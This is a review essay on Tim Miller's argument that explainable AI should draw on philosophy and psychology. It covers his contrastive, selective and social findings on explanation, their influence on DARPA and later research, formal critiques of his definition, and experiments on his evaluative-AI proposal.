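# The influence and criticism of Tim Miller's social-science approach to explainable AI

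## What Miller argued about explanation

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It goes back to the expert systems of the 1980s, which reasoned from hand-written rules and could list the rules they had applied. Interest faded, then revived in the 2010s as machine learning produced models that even their builders found hard to understand. Researchers then worked on the assumption that people would be more willing to trust a system they understood. Tim Miller gives accountability as another motive in *Explainable artificial intelligence*, a chapter for general readers. He argues that if people want to hold organisations to account for the decisions of inscrutable algorithms, someone has to be able to explain why those decisions were made.

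Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne and later the University of Queensland, is best known for arguing that explainable AI (XAI) should start from what philosophers and psychologists had already learned about explanation. Beginning in 2017, he said that AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is when they wrote programs to explain decisions to people. Philosophers had worked on that question for a very long time, and psychologists had run experiments on it for decades.

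### The inmates and the asylum

Miller first made the case in *Explainable AI* (2017), a workshop paper written with two Melbourne colleagues, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg. They warned of "inmates running the asylum", a phrase they took from Alan Cooper's book on software design. Cooper complained that programmers, left in charge of design, make software that suits programmers. The parallel in XAI is that the experts who understand a model best are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation of it will help a lay user.

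Miller and his two co-authors tested the complaint by scanning the workshop's reading list. The organisers had asked the community to send in related work, and by 16 May 2017 their website listed 23 articles, none suggested by Miller or his co-authors. They excluded one, a survey by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, because it belonged to the literature they wanted people to read. They judged 17 of the other 22 to be about explainable AI. For each article they checked whether it cited experimental research on how humans explain things, whether it built an algorithm on that research, and whether its authors had evaluated their work with data from human behavioural studies.

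Of the 17 papers, 11 cited no qualifying social science, four cited some, and one built an algorithm on it. The last was unclear because Miller and his two coauthors could not obtain one of the references. Three of the 17 were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate. Four of the other 14 used human data in their evaluations.

These numbers are small, and Miller and colleagues call the scan "merely illustrative". Their appendix lists the one article credited with building an algorithm on social science as a survey paper, so even that count looks doubtful. An article by Ribeiro and colleagues on explaining classifiers scored zero for social science, although it reported experiments on how people judge explanations, and Miller and colleagues make a point of praising the article. The scan is fair evidence that XAI researchers seldom read this literature, but it cannot show that their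 explanations were worse as a result. The shortage of human testing remained a complaint. For example, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) cites a conference paper titled *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

### From people to machines

Miller (2018) made the argument at length in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. He reviewed more than 250 social-science publications on explanation and presented a selection of them. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the survey in 2019, the year citations usually give, and papers such as *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) still cite it.

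Miller argues that findings about how people explain things to each other apply to machines, partly because the listener is still a person with the same habits. He also cites a 1944 experiment in which Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving about. The viewers attributed intentions, emotions and personalities to the shapes. Miller reasons that people will likewise expect an AI system to explain itself in the terms they use for human behaviour. He infers this from how people describe artificial things, not from tests of machine explanations, and much of the survey rests on similar inferences.

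Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, given by an explainer to an explainee. He draws four findings about this exchange from the literature.

### Why this rather than that

The first is that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than something else they had in mind. The full question is "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact (what happened) and Q is the foil (the alternative that did not). A contrastive explanation cites what made the difference between the two. For example, "because she was hot" is a good answer to why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not to why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either one.

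Miller's running example is an imaginary program that sorts images of arthropods for entomologists, using a few simple features.

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

In one of Miller's examples, a user asks why a program labelled an image a spider instead of a beetle. The program replies that the animal has eight legs, as spiders do, while beetles have six. It can leave out the stinger because neither animal has one. Spiders and beetles differ in four of the listed features, however, and contrast alone does not settle which to mention. Miller also compares a fly with a beetle. Their listed features match except for the number of eyes (a fly has five and a beetle two), so only one answer is available.

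The user then asks how the program knows there are eight legs, and the program highlights them on the image. When the user asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, it points to its training data, where almost every eight-legged animal was labelled "spider". The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the program answers that its function is only to classify arthropods. Miller describes the exchange as idealised. It shows that a short conversation can cover feature detection, the training data and the purpose of the system, and that the program has to keep track of what it has already told the user.

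Contrastive questions are also easier to answer. The philosopher Peter Lipton, from whom Miller takes the words "fact" and "foil", argued that an explainer can answer one without knowing all the causes of P, because only the difference between the fact and the foil matters. However, people often ask "why P?" without stating the foil. If the explainer reads this as "why P rather than not P?", a proper answer has to list every cause of P, as Lipton showed. Miller suggests, among other options, using the normal case as the foil, so a patient with a positive result for glaucoma would hear how they differ from a typical person without it.

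The literature is less unanimous than this finding suggests. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think that some why-questions have no hidden foil and come from plain curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* reports that even in contrast situations, participants preferred an explanation naming several factors that together sufficed for the effect over one naming only the factor that differed. If users of AI systems are like these participants, they may find an answer that mentions only legs incomplete.

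### Picking causes

Miller's second finding is that explanations are selective. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and an explainer offers one or two causes out of many. Miller illustrates this with a story that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote for an experiment, in which a Mr Jones dies in a car crash. The story is only a few paragraphs long, but its causal chain has more than 20 events and 30 causes, all relevant to the crash.

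Kahneman and Tversky asked people to undo the accident by completing a sentence beginning "if only". People tended to change the route when Mr Jones had driven home an unusual way, and the time when he had taken his usual route but left early. They changed what was abnormal, which was not necessarily the least probable event in the story. In a second study, participants who took the side of the other driver's family more often changed what that driver had done. Further experiments in the survey found that people preferred to change deliberate actions over accidents and, in some settings, recent events over earlier ones.

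Selection is biased in the sense that it follows regular preferences that the causal facts alone do not determine. For XAI, Miller argues that extracting and displaying the causes of an output is only causal attribution, which is often the easier part of the job. A person or program must still choose the few causes that are relevant to the question a particular person is asking. At the time, he knew of no study that had used human biases to make that choice.

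### The doctor's patient

Miller summarizes his third finding as "Probabilities probably don't matter", but adds that truth and likelihood do. He argues that citing a statistic explains less well than citing a cause. For example, a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. He also argues that the most likely explanation is not always the one people find best.

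In *Explainable AI*, a talk that reused the "inmates" title, Miller (2020) illustrated this second part with the example of a doctor diagnosing a patient who has gained weight, is tired and feels sick. The doctor thinks there is an 80% chance that the patient has stopped exercising, which would explain the weight gain. There is also a 50% chance of mononucleosis, which would explain the fatigue, and a 50% chance of a stomach virus, which would explain the nausea. The doctor puts the chance of pregnancy, which would explain all three symptoms, at 15%. The question is whether the best explanation is pregnancy or the three other causes together.

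If the three causes are independent, the chance of all of them at once is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.20, or 20%, compared with 15% for pregnancy. In that case, anyone who answers "pregnancy" has preferred the simpler explanation to the more probable one. If the causes are not independent, the joint chance could be anywhere from zero to 50%, depending on whether they tend to exclude each other or occur together.

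Miller's example comes from a 1993 experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall, in which the patient was called Cheryl and participants favoured pregnancy as the explanation. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, pointed out that the participants also judged the three-part explanation less likely, so the experiment could not separate a preference for simplicity from a preference for probability. She therefore tested the two against each other using aliens and invented diseases. One disease caused both of an alien's symptoms, and two others caused one symptom each. When participants had no figures for how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease. She then gave 144 students those figures. Even when the pair was ten times as likely as the single disease, over a third still found the single disease more satisfying. As a group, the students weighed the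 frequencies about correctly but started with odds of roughly four to one in favour of the simpler explanation. Applied to Miller's patient, that preference would outweigh odds of four to three against pregnancy, and about three people in four would still say "pregnancy". This is only a rough estimate, because the patient is human and has three symptoms, while the aliens had two.

The preference can also distort what people believe afterwards. In another of Lombrozo's experiments, some participants chose the single disease even though it was half as likely as the pair. On average, they estimated that disease's frequency at 19%, while those who chose the pair estimated it at 8%. The true figure was about 7%.

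The preference is fragile, though. When the odds favoured the pair of diseases by three to two, 61% still chose the single disease, but the share fell to 17% when Lombrozo also stated how many aliens had both diseases. *How Does Explanatory Virtue Determine Probability Estimation?* reports little or no effect of simplicity, and suggests that stating the joint probability may be the reason. A system that printed "20%" next to "15%" might therefore remove much of the effect that the doctor example relies on. The preference also depends on causal structure. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, it was strongest when one cause competed with two to explain two separate effects, which is close to the doctor's case. It reversed when there was one effect and either of the two causes could have produced it alone.

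The doctor is also guessing at causes in the world, whereas Miller holds that a program explaining its own output doesn't need to guess because it is certain of the causes of its decisions. He still makes a general recommendation. If the aim is to report the likeliest causes, simplicity, generality and fit with the explainee's existing beliefs can help to choose among them. If the aim is to win trust, a designer may rank these qualities "beside or even above likelihood". Miller recognizes that the explainer's goal then differs from that of the explainee, who wants to understand the decision.

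### Explanation as conversation

The fourth finding is that explanations are social. Miller draws on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who distinguished working out why something happened from explaining it to someone. Explaining it to someone is a conversation, and follows the conversational maxims set out by the philosopher Paul Grice: say what you believe, say no more than is needed, be relevant, and be clear. An explainer who follows these maxims leaves out causes the listener already knows.

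People appear to fit their explanations to what the listener knows without being told to. Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, a pupil charged with assault after a school fight, and asked them to explain the assault to someone else. Some participants believed the listener already knew about George, while others believed the listener knew about the fight. Both groups picked causes they thought the listener was missing.

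Irrelevant details can change a listener's judgment as well as waste their time. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Adding irrelevant facts about the student made the predictions less extreme in both cases. The effect disappeared in a follow-up study when participants were told that the facts had been chosen at random, which suggests that people normally assume a speaker mentions things for a reason. Miller infers that showing a user a whole causal chain risks obscuring the part that answers the question. He also allows for conversation without words. A user could ask a question by clicking on part of an image, and the system could answer by highlighting another part.

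### What he did not claim

Miller's survey is about everyday explanation, meaning why a particular decision or event came about. It covers scientific explanation of general relationships only where relevant to everyday explanation. He conceded that not every application can feasibly incorporate the four findings. The psychological models would need refining and extending before a working system could use them, and he expected this work to require close collaboration between AI researchers and social scientists.

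Miller and colleagues also take a milder position on testing than their talk of inmates suggests. They accept proxy studies, which evaluate explanations without human participants, especially for methods at an early stage, and they consider purely computational problems worth studying. They do not ask for a human experiment in every XAI paper. In a later talk, *Explainable AI* (2021), Miller told researchers that validation on human data is necessary "at some point". The survey also assumes that the machine decides first and explains afterwards, which Miller came to question in 2023.

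## How the argument spread through research and policy

Miller's argument could lead XAI researchers to cite it, design different explanations, or start testing explanations on the people meant to use them. Citing an argument is much easier than recruiting participants and running tests, so a much-cited argument may still have changed little in practice.

### Why researchers took it up

In *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022), industry researchers Vera Liao of Microsoft Research and Kush Varshney of IBM Research argue for Miller's approach. They say that whether an explanation works depends on the person who receives it, so a developer can expose every detail of a model and still leave the user confused. Users' needs also change with the task. A doctor learning to use a risk-assessment system wants an overview of it, but later wants to know why it gave one patient a high score.

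Evidence suggests that explanations designed without users in mind often disappoint. Several studies found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved people's decisions. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants predicted apartment prices with a model's help, and those who could see how the model weighed each feature were worse at noticing its mistakes. Eiband and colleagues gave users of a nutrition recommender explanations with no useful content, and users showed about as much trust as they did with real explanations. Liao and Varshney connect such failures with the complaint that "inmates are running the asylum", meaning that AI researchers design explanations for themselves rather than for users.

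These results support Miller's claim that researchers' intuitions are a poor guide to what makes a good explanation, but they provide much less evidence for his proposed solution. If people trust an explanation that contains no information, they may also trust a well-phrased contrastive one without understanding the model any better.

Liao and Varshney call Miller's survey "seminal" and treat it as the best example of theory-driven design, which starts from theories of how people explain things and works towards software. They say the survey significantly influenced XAI within two years of publication. Miller commented on their chapter before it was published, so their assessment is not entirely independent.

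### DARPA's own psychologists

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, had similar ideas before Miller published his. According to the website of XAITK, the programme's software toolkit, DARPA formulated its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders on 11 August 2016, Gunning (2016) said the programme was for end users who depend on a system's decisions. He listed questions such a user might ask, including "Why did you do that?" and the contrastive question "Why not something else?"

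Gunning expected to fund 8 to 12 development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. Every team needed a machine-learning group and a group specialising in human-computer interaction. He also wanted a separate team to work on the psychology of explanation. This team would summarise existing theories within a year and advise the developers. It would then build a computational model to predict how good an explanation would be, and check the predictions against the programme's test results.

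That job went to a team led from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. Its members included Robert Hoffman of the institute, Gary Klein of the firm MacroCognition and Shane Mueller of Michigan Technological University. In February 2019 the team published *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), an expanded version of its literature review. One entry in the review's long table of key XAI papers covers both Miller's survey and the 2017 workshop paper. From these two papers the team took the complaints that researchers build XAI systems for developers and run too few tests of human performance, along with some proposed methods of assessment and a review of everyday explanation.

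The entry also credits Miller with the view that the most important factor is "not necessarily the validity of the causal cue" but simplicity, generality and coherence. This overstates his claim, because he treated these qualities as being as important as likelihood, or more important, only for some purposes.

The psychologists already knew their own field's research on explanation. They cite Hilton and Lipton directly on contrastive reasoning, and other researchers going back to the 1970s on explanation as dialogue. They do not cite Miller in either passage. His survey was more useful to computer scientists who had never read this literature.

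*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), a progress report on the programme, cites Miller's survey once, as an example of research on explainability from cognitive psychology. Some of the systems it describes nonetheless resemble what he recommended. The defence contractor Raytheon BBN was building one that answered questions about images and used contrastive language to rule out the alternatives. A team at the University of California, Berkeley planned to choose explanations using a model of the user's beliefs. Gunning and Aha link the Raytheon system to argumentation theory and do not credit Miller for either system.

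Miller and DARPA probably influenced each other. Miller cited grant solicitations as one sign that interest in XAI had revived. Gunning and Aha's report cites a 2018 article on explaining deep networks by Hoffman, "T. Miller", Mueller, Klein and William Clancey. If this is Tim Miller, as seems very likely, he was writing with DARPA's psychologists within a year or so of first releasing his survey.

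DARPA's clearest contribution was to testing. Gunning and Aha wrote that an explanation's effectiveness depends on how it helps users, so measuring it takes experiments with people, although automatic measurement would be convenient. The Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's evaluator, prepared a framework in which users would do a task under four conditions: with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, or with a conventional system that could not produce explanations. The developers would measure users' satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance on the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. Gunning had listed these measures in August 2016, before Miller's survey appeared, so DARPA's commitment to testing cannot have come from the survey.

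Even so, as the programme was ending, the psychologists were still unhappy with the wider field. In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) complained that XAI systems often began and ended with an algorithm built on an untested idea about explanation. Miller and his co-authors had made much the same complaint four years earlier.

### What designers took from it

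Designers took up the finding on contrast most readily. Liao and Varshney say it inspired many researchers to work on counterfactual explanations, which state how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output. For example, a patient whom a model rates as high-risk could learn which changes would lower the rating. They also describe a method by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues that tries to turn both contrast and selection into something a program can compute. It weighs the evidence for one answer against the evidence for others. For example, a fever might rule out a cold in favour of bronchitis or pneumonia, and chills might then point to pneumonia.

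It is hard to say how much of the work on contrast would have happened without Miller. Brian Lim and Anind Dey were already studying how software could answer "why not" questions in 2009, and DARPA had its own version in 2016. Liao and her collaborators also arrived at contrast in another way, by interviewing 20 designers about the questions that users ask across 16 machine-learning applications. They sorted more than 50 questions into nine categories, including why the system had not made a different prediction and how to get a different one. Liao and Varshney say this work built on earlier research into users' questions and on the social-science literature, for which they cite Hilton. Miller seems to have given researchers a theory and a shared vocabulary for work several of them were already doing.

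Miller's findings on selection and conversation were slower to reach working systems. Liao and Varshney explained why using a theory by the psychologist Bertram Malle, which they took from Miller's survey. Malle divides explaining into two processes, working out what information is available and deciding what to tell the listener. The second depends on whether the aim is to teach, win trust or assign blame. Liao and Varshney judged that technical work on XAI had dealt mainly with the first process and left the second almost unexplored. They thought the major challenge was to turn theories like Malle's into computational and design frameworks.

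Miller argued that explanation is a conversation, but few of the systems in a later review could hold one. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 articles reporting 121 user studies. The articles that described their designs contained 86 explanation set-ups, and users could interact with the explanation in 44 of them. The most common interactive type was the dashboard, with 21 examples, compared with four chatbots. Only one article used spoken explanations. Zhang and colleagues last searched for articles in January 2024, so their count misses most of the work on chatbots that use large language models.

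### A talk at the National Academies

On 29 July 2021, Miller presented the argument at an event of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. He addressed AI researchers as "fellow inmates" and social scientists as "wardens". He asked the social scientists to help link their research to XAI and to study how people and explaining systems should interact. He reported that his laboratory had applied the insights to several kinds of AI, including computer vision and automated planning, in areas ranging from credit scoring to illegal fishing. On his slide, he wrote that this was done "with good results!" but included no figures.

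For advice on testing, Miller referred his audience to a 2018 paper on metrics for XAI by Hoffman and colleagues, which came from the work of DARPA's psychologists.

The talk is evidence that a body close to government heard the argument, but not that any official changed a rule or standard because of it. Lawmakers also had their own reasons to want explanations. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, before Miller's survey, requires organisations to give people affected by automated decisions "meaningful information about the logic involved". Miller's findings suggest one way to make this information meaningful, such as telling an applicant why a bank refused a loan rather than granting it.

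### Whether researchers now test on people

If Miller's argument has changed how researchers work, more of them should be testing their explanations on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) examines how many do. Working with a librarian, the team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched Scopus, a large database of research publications, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. They narrowed these to 253 that also used a phrase suggesting human involvement, such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback".

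Three people scored each of the 253 papers. They excluded 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested the method on people in some way. Dividing 128 by 18,254 gives the 0.7% on which the paper's title is based.

That figure is almost certainly too low. The team did not read the roughly 18,000 papers outside the group of 253, and counted all of them as untested. The search also required the second word of the phrase to be one like "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview", so it would have missed abstracts that mentioned only a "user study" or "participants". *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a review whose search terms included "user study" and "participant", identified 97 papers that tested explanations on people. Another review, *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), found 52 publications with user studies of a single XAI technique,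 saliency maps, which are images that highlight the parts of a picture that mattered most to a model.

Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would include human tests. The smaller surveys they cite suggest the error could be even larger, at least for some parts of the field.

| Survey | Papers examined | Tested on people |
|---|---|---|
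| Miller and colleagues (2017) | 14 papers with something to evaluate, from a workshop reading list | 4 (29%) |
| Wells and Bednarz (2021) | 25 papers on XAI for reinforcement learning | 8 (32%) |
| Nauta and colleagues (2023) | 300 papers from leading AI conferences | about 1 in 5 |
| Suh and colleagues (2025) | 18,254 papers in Scopus | 128 (0.7%) |

The surveys with higher figures examined narrower groups of papers, in which human testing may be more common. The share of XAI papers that include a test on people could be anywhere from 0.7% to a third, so by any of these figures most papers don't include one.

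The figures in the first and last rows, 29% and 0.7%, do not establish a decline because the two surveys selected papers differently. Miller and his co-authors read everything on a short list, whereas Suh and colleagues excluded workshop papers and used keywords to decide which papers to read. Suh and colleagues also say the 2017 scan found no human testing, although it found four papers that used human data. They did not repeat the scan's other measure, whether researchers build on social science, because they found the criterion unclear and possibly outdated.

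The amount of human testing has grown, though its share of the field is uncertain. Most of the publications on saliency maps appeared after 2020, and the user study was the main contribution in about half of them. Miller's influence could explain the increase, but so could DARPA's programme or simply the growth of XAI.

Many of the tests are weak. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues counted as validated, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some had only two or three expert participants, and many recruited students to judge systems meant for professionals such as doctors or pilots. Researchers often just asked whether an explanation was explainable, yes or no, or compared their own explanation with one that contained grammatical errors. In 2019, DARPA's psychologists had urged XAI researchers to report their participants and procedures as fully as experimental psychologists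 do.

Suh and colleagues also checked whether researchers who cite the "inmates" paper follow its call to test explanations on people. Its citations are rising, by about 15 between 2018 and 2019 and by about 100 between 2023 and 2024, but only 11 of the 253 papers cited it. Six of those 11 (55%) had tested their explanations on people, compared with 54% of all the papers scored. This gives no sign that researchers who cite the paper are more likely to test on people, though 11 papers are too few to rule out a real difference. All 11 came from a group chosen for mentioning human evaluation, where the rate of testing was already high. The comparison also leaves out papers that cite only Miller's longer and better-known survey.

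## Whether the findings can be built into systems that help people

Miller reported that people's explanations are contrastive, selected and social, but a researcher could accept all of this and still not know how to program a system that explains in the same way. A programmer needs a rule that takes a model, an input and a user's question and returns an answer. If two programmers can follow Miller's findings faithfully and still produce different explanations, a test of either program is only weak evidence for or against the findings.

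Miller's example of a spider and a beetle shows how wide the gap is between the findings and a working program. The program in his dialogue cites only legs, but an instruction to cite what differs would allow 15 answers, one for each combination of the four features that distinguish the two animals. The finding that people select only some causes when they explain something should narrow these down, but much of the evidence for it comes from stories about accidents and human actions. People favour abnormal and deliberate causes, which gives no obvious reason to cite legs rather than wings. Legs seem the natural choice because most readers know that spiders have eight, but the programmer would have to tell the program that readers know this.

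Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference in July 2026, make a similar complaint about the whole field. They say researchers have no agreed definition of an explanation, and often no precise definition of the type they are working on. They used a language model to help classify 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 77% proposed a new method, while only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. These figures are approximate, because when the team checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand, they agreed with 88% of them. They suggest looking for a definition in philosophy and psychology, and cite Miller's survey as one place to start.

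Moshkovitz and colleagues make an exception for counterfactual explanations, which have the clear goal of finding the smallest change to the input that would change the output. However, which change is smallest depends on the measure used. By a simple count, for example, losing two legs and gaining two wings are changes of the same size. McAreavey and Liu (2023) point out in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* that the measures researchers use often have little theoretical or empirical justification.

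### A formal definition of contrast

Miller published a formal definition of contrastive explanation in 2021. He built it on the work of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who represent causes as variables linked by equations. In their framework, one can intervene on a variable by fixing its value and letting the equations work out the rest. An event X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

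- X and the outcome both happened.
- Changing X would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values.
- X contains nothing unnecessary, so no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

Whether a cause is also an explanation depends on what the person receiving it knows. Halpern and Pearl represent this knowledge as the set of situations the person considers possible. Under their original definition, for X to explain an outcome, the person must know that the outcome happened but not be sure of X. X must also include an actual cause of the outcome in every situation the person considers possible in which X occurs.

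Miller's version replaces X with a pair of values for the same variable. The first is the variable's actual value, which must be part of a cause of the fact. The second is a different value, which must be part of a cause of the foil in some hypothetical case where the foil happens. For the spider and the beetle, the pair might be eight legs and six legs. A pair can cover several variables, and it must include any further difference that meets these conditions.

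McAreavey and Liu show that this definition goes wrong in a standard example about a forest fire. The forest burns if lightning strikes, or if someone drops a match where there is benzine, a flammable liquid. The explainee knows that lightning struck but not whether anyone dropped a match. They also know that if someone did drop a match, there was benzine. They ask why the forest burned rather than not burning.

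The natural answer is lightning, but none of the four explanations given by Miller's definition mentions it. They are that someone dropped a match, that nobody dropped a match, that there was benzine, and that there was no benzine. McAreavey and Liu call the explanation that nobody dropped a match "seemingly nonsensical".

The fault lies in the original definition of explanation that Miller used. Under that definition, lightning alone does not explain the fire, partly because the explainee already knows about the lightning. They also think a match may have landed on benzine, which would have burned the forest without the lightning. The original definition therefore accepts lightning only in combination with another fact, such as "lightning struck and nobody dropped a match". Miller's definition can use part of such a combination, and here it keeps the irrelevant part.

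To repair Miller's definition, McAreavey and Liu keep its structure but change the definition of ordinary explanation it relies on. They prove that his definition is an instance of a general scheme that can use any definition of ordinary explanation, as long as the fact and the foil cannot both happen. They then try two newer definitions, one by Halpern and one by Borner, which put more weight on whether a cause is enough to bring about the outcome. Under either one, lightning explains the fire and the absence of a match does not. Both still count the dropped match as an explanation of the fire, and both count the fire as an explanation of itself.

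This work answers part of the objection by giving "why P rather than Q?" an exact meaning. To use it, a programmer would still need a causal model, a record of what the user believes, and a way to choose between explanations when several pass the test. McAreavey and Liu worked with textbook examples and left the analysis of existing XAI methods for later.

### Letting users or language models choose

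Other researchers have tried to build selection into software without defining it in general. In *Selective Explanations*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had participants judge whether reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI system that highlighted important words. The system collected people's opinions about which words were relevant in a small sample of reviews, predicted which words a user would find relevant in new ones, and gave those words priority.

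In two experiments, with 118 and 161 participants, Lai and colleagues found evidence that selected explanations improved decisions and reduced over-reliance (following an AI system when it is wrong). Participants who gave their own opinions also found the AI more useful, but reported a heavier workload. The study provides a working rule for selecting explanations, though only for one task and one meaning of "relevant".

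*iLLuMinaTE*, a system by Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024), predicts whether a student will pass an online course, then uses a language model to explain the prediction, following instructions based on a theory of explanation. One set of instructions, based on research that Miller's survey covers, includes "prefer abnormal causes" but leaves the choice of which causes count as abnormal to the model.

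In a study with 114 university students, participants preferred these explanations to the output of standard XAI methods 89.52% of the time. Their ratings did not differ significantly between theories, so they may simply have liked the readable, practical advice. Swamy and colleagues also reported that student performance improved by 13.5% to 20.7%, but this was in a simulation where students followed the advice.

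### Whether people prefer contrast

Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested directly whether people like contrastive and selective explanations. They analysed responses from 698 US adults, whom they had surveyed in 2022. Each participant read one of six scenarios in which an AI system refused a loan, made a medical diagnosis, predicted a late arrival or recommended a film. They then ranked six explanations of the result:

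- a complete explanation that gave all the causes
- a counterfactual explanation of what would have changed the result
- a contrast with another person who got the opposite result
- a contrast with the participant's own earlier situation
- a brief comparison with someone who got the same result
- a thorough comparison with someone who got the same result

Participants ranked the complete explanation highest overall, and also for being sufficient, understandable, trustworthy and useful. The main exception was the loan refusal, where the counterfactual explanation and the contrast with another applicant were the most popular. For the late arrival, a contrast with the user's normal journey did about as well as the complete explanation. People seem to value contrast most when they have an obvious foil, such as getting the loan or arriving on time.

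All the contrastive explanations in the study were short, so participants may have disliked the missing information more than the comparison. But of the 77 who commented on comparison, 13 wanted none at all and 14 did not want the system to compare them with other people. The complete explanations also covered only the details of a written scenario, so people might feel differently about a complete account of a model with hundreds of inputs.

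People's preference for one type of explanation over another is weak evidence that it helps them. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 people practise choosing the best age to start claiming US Social Security benefits. One group got useful explanations, another got explanations with no new information, and the third got none. In a later test, the group with useful explanations earned larger bonuses for accuracy than either of the other groups, but participants found the useful and uninformative explanations equally satisfying.

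### Miller's case against recommendations

Miller came to doubt that explaining a recommendation was the right way to help someone decide. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, Miller (2023) noted that people over-rely on AI systems but also under-rely on them, ignoring them when they are right. Researchers had hoped that explanations would reduce both errors. However, Miller cited experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and by Gajos and Mamykina in which explanations did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it, apparently because participants paid little attention to them. He had seen something similar in a study of expert board-game players, many of whom did not really engage with an AI assistant's recommendations or explanations.

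Miller also criticised the way XAI systems use contrastive explanation. Suppose a system recommends diagnosis A and a doctor asks why it did not choose B. The system gives reasons for A and against B, but none for B or against A. Miller called this "persuasive" because it supports the machine's answer.

His alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against whichever options the person wants to consider, and does not necessarily recommend one. He sketched a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible conditions to three. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then look at another condition in the same way.

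Miller based the design on research into how experts decide. According to the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues, people use intuition to reach a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. Miller also cited Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did little better. The trainees who made the best decisions reached a conclusion quickly and then looked for evidence against it.

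In line with his earlier findings, Miller said that explanations should still be contrastive and selective, and that a system could compare any two options a person was considering. He intended evaluative AI for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to think about. He admitted that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that his approach would probably demand more mental effort.

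### Two tests of evaluative AI

Two experiments tested the proposal and got different results. Both used the Brier score, which measures how close people's stated probabilities are to the truth. The score for each answer is the squared difference between the stated probability and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong. Someone who is 80% sure scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. The final score is the average across answers, and lower is better.

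Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Their system measured the evidence from each feature of a house with a formula called weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature if the option is true) ÷ P(feature if the option is false)]

For example, if 60% of high-priced houses had a fireplace and 30% of other houses did, a fireplace would have a weight of log 2, or about 0.69, in favour of a high price. A negative weight counts against the option, and a weight of zero makes no difference. If the features are independent, the system can add their weights.

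One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence but wasn't told the recommendation or which price the evidence referred to. The evaluative AI group saw evidence for and against all three prices, with no recommendation. This group had the best average Brier score, 0.267, compared with 0.290 for the first group and 0.295 for the second. The differences were statistically significant but small, and the groups took about the same time.

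Evaluative AI also reduced over-reliance. When the model was wrong, participants who saw its recommendation went along with it 74% of the time, compared with 53% in the evaluative AI group. Under-reliance was higher with evaluative AI (24% compared with 18%), but well below the 41% in the group that saw evidence without knowing which price it was about. Evidence could also mislead people. In a follow-up study of how participants reasoned, all the evidence for one house favoured a medium price, and everyone in the evaluative AI group chose it, although the correct answer was high.

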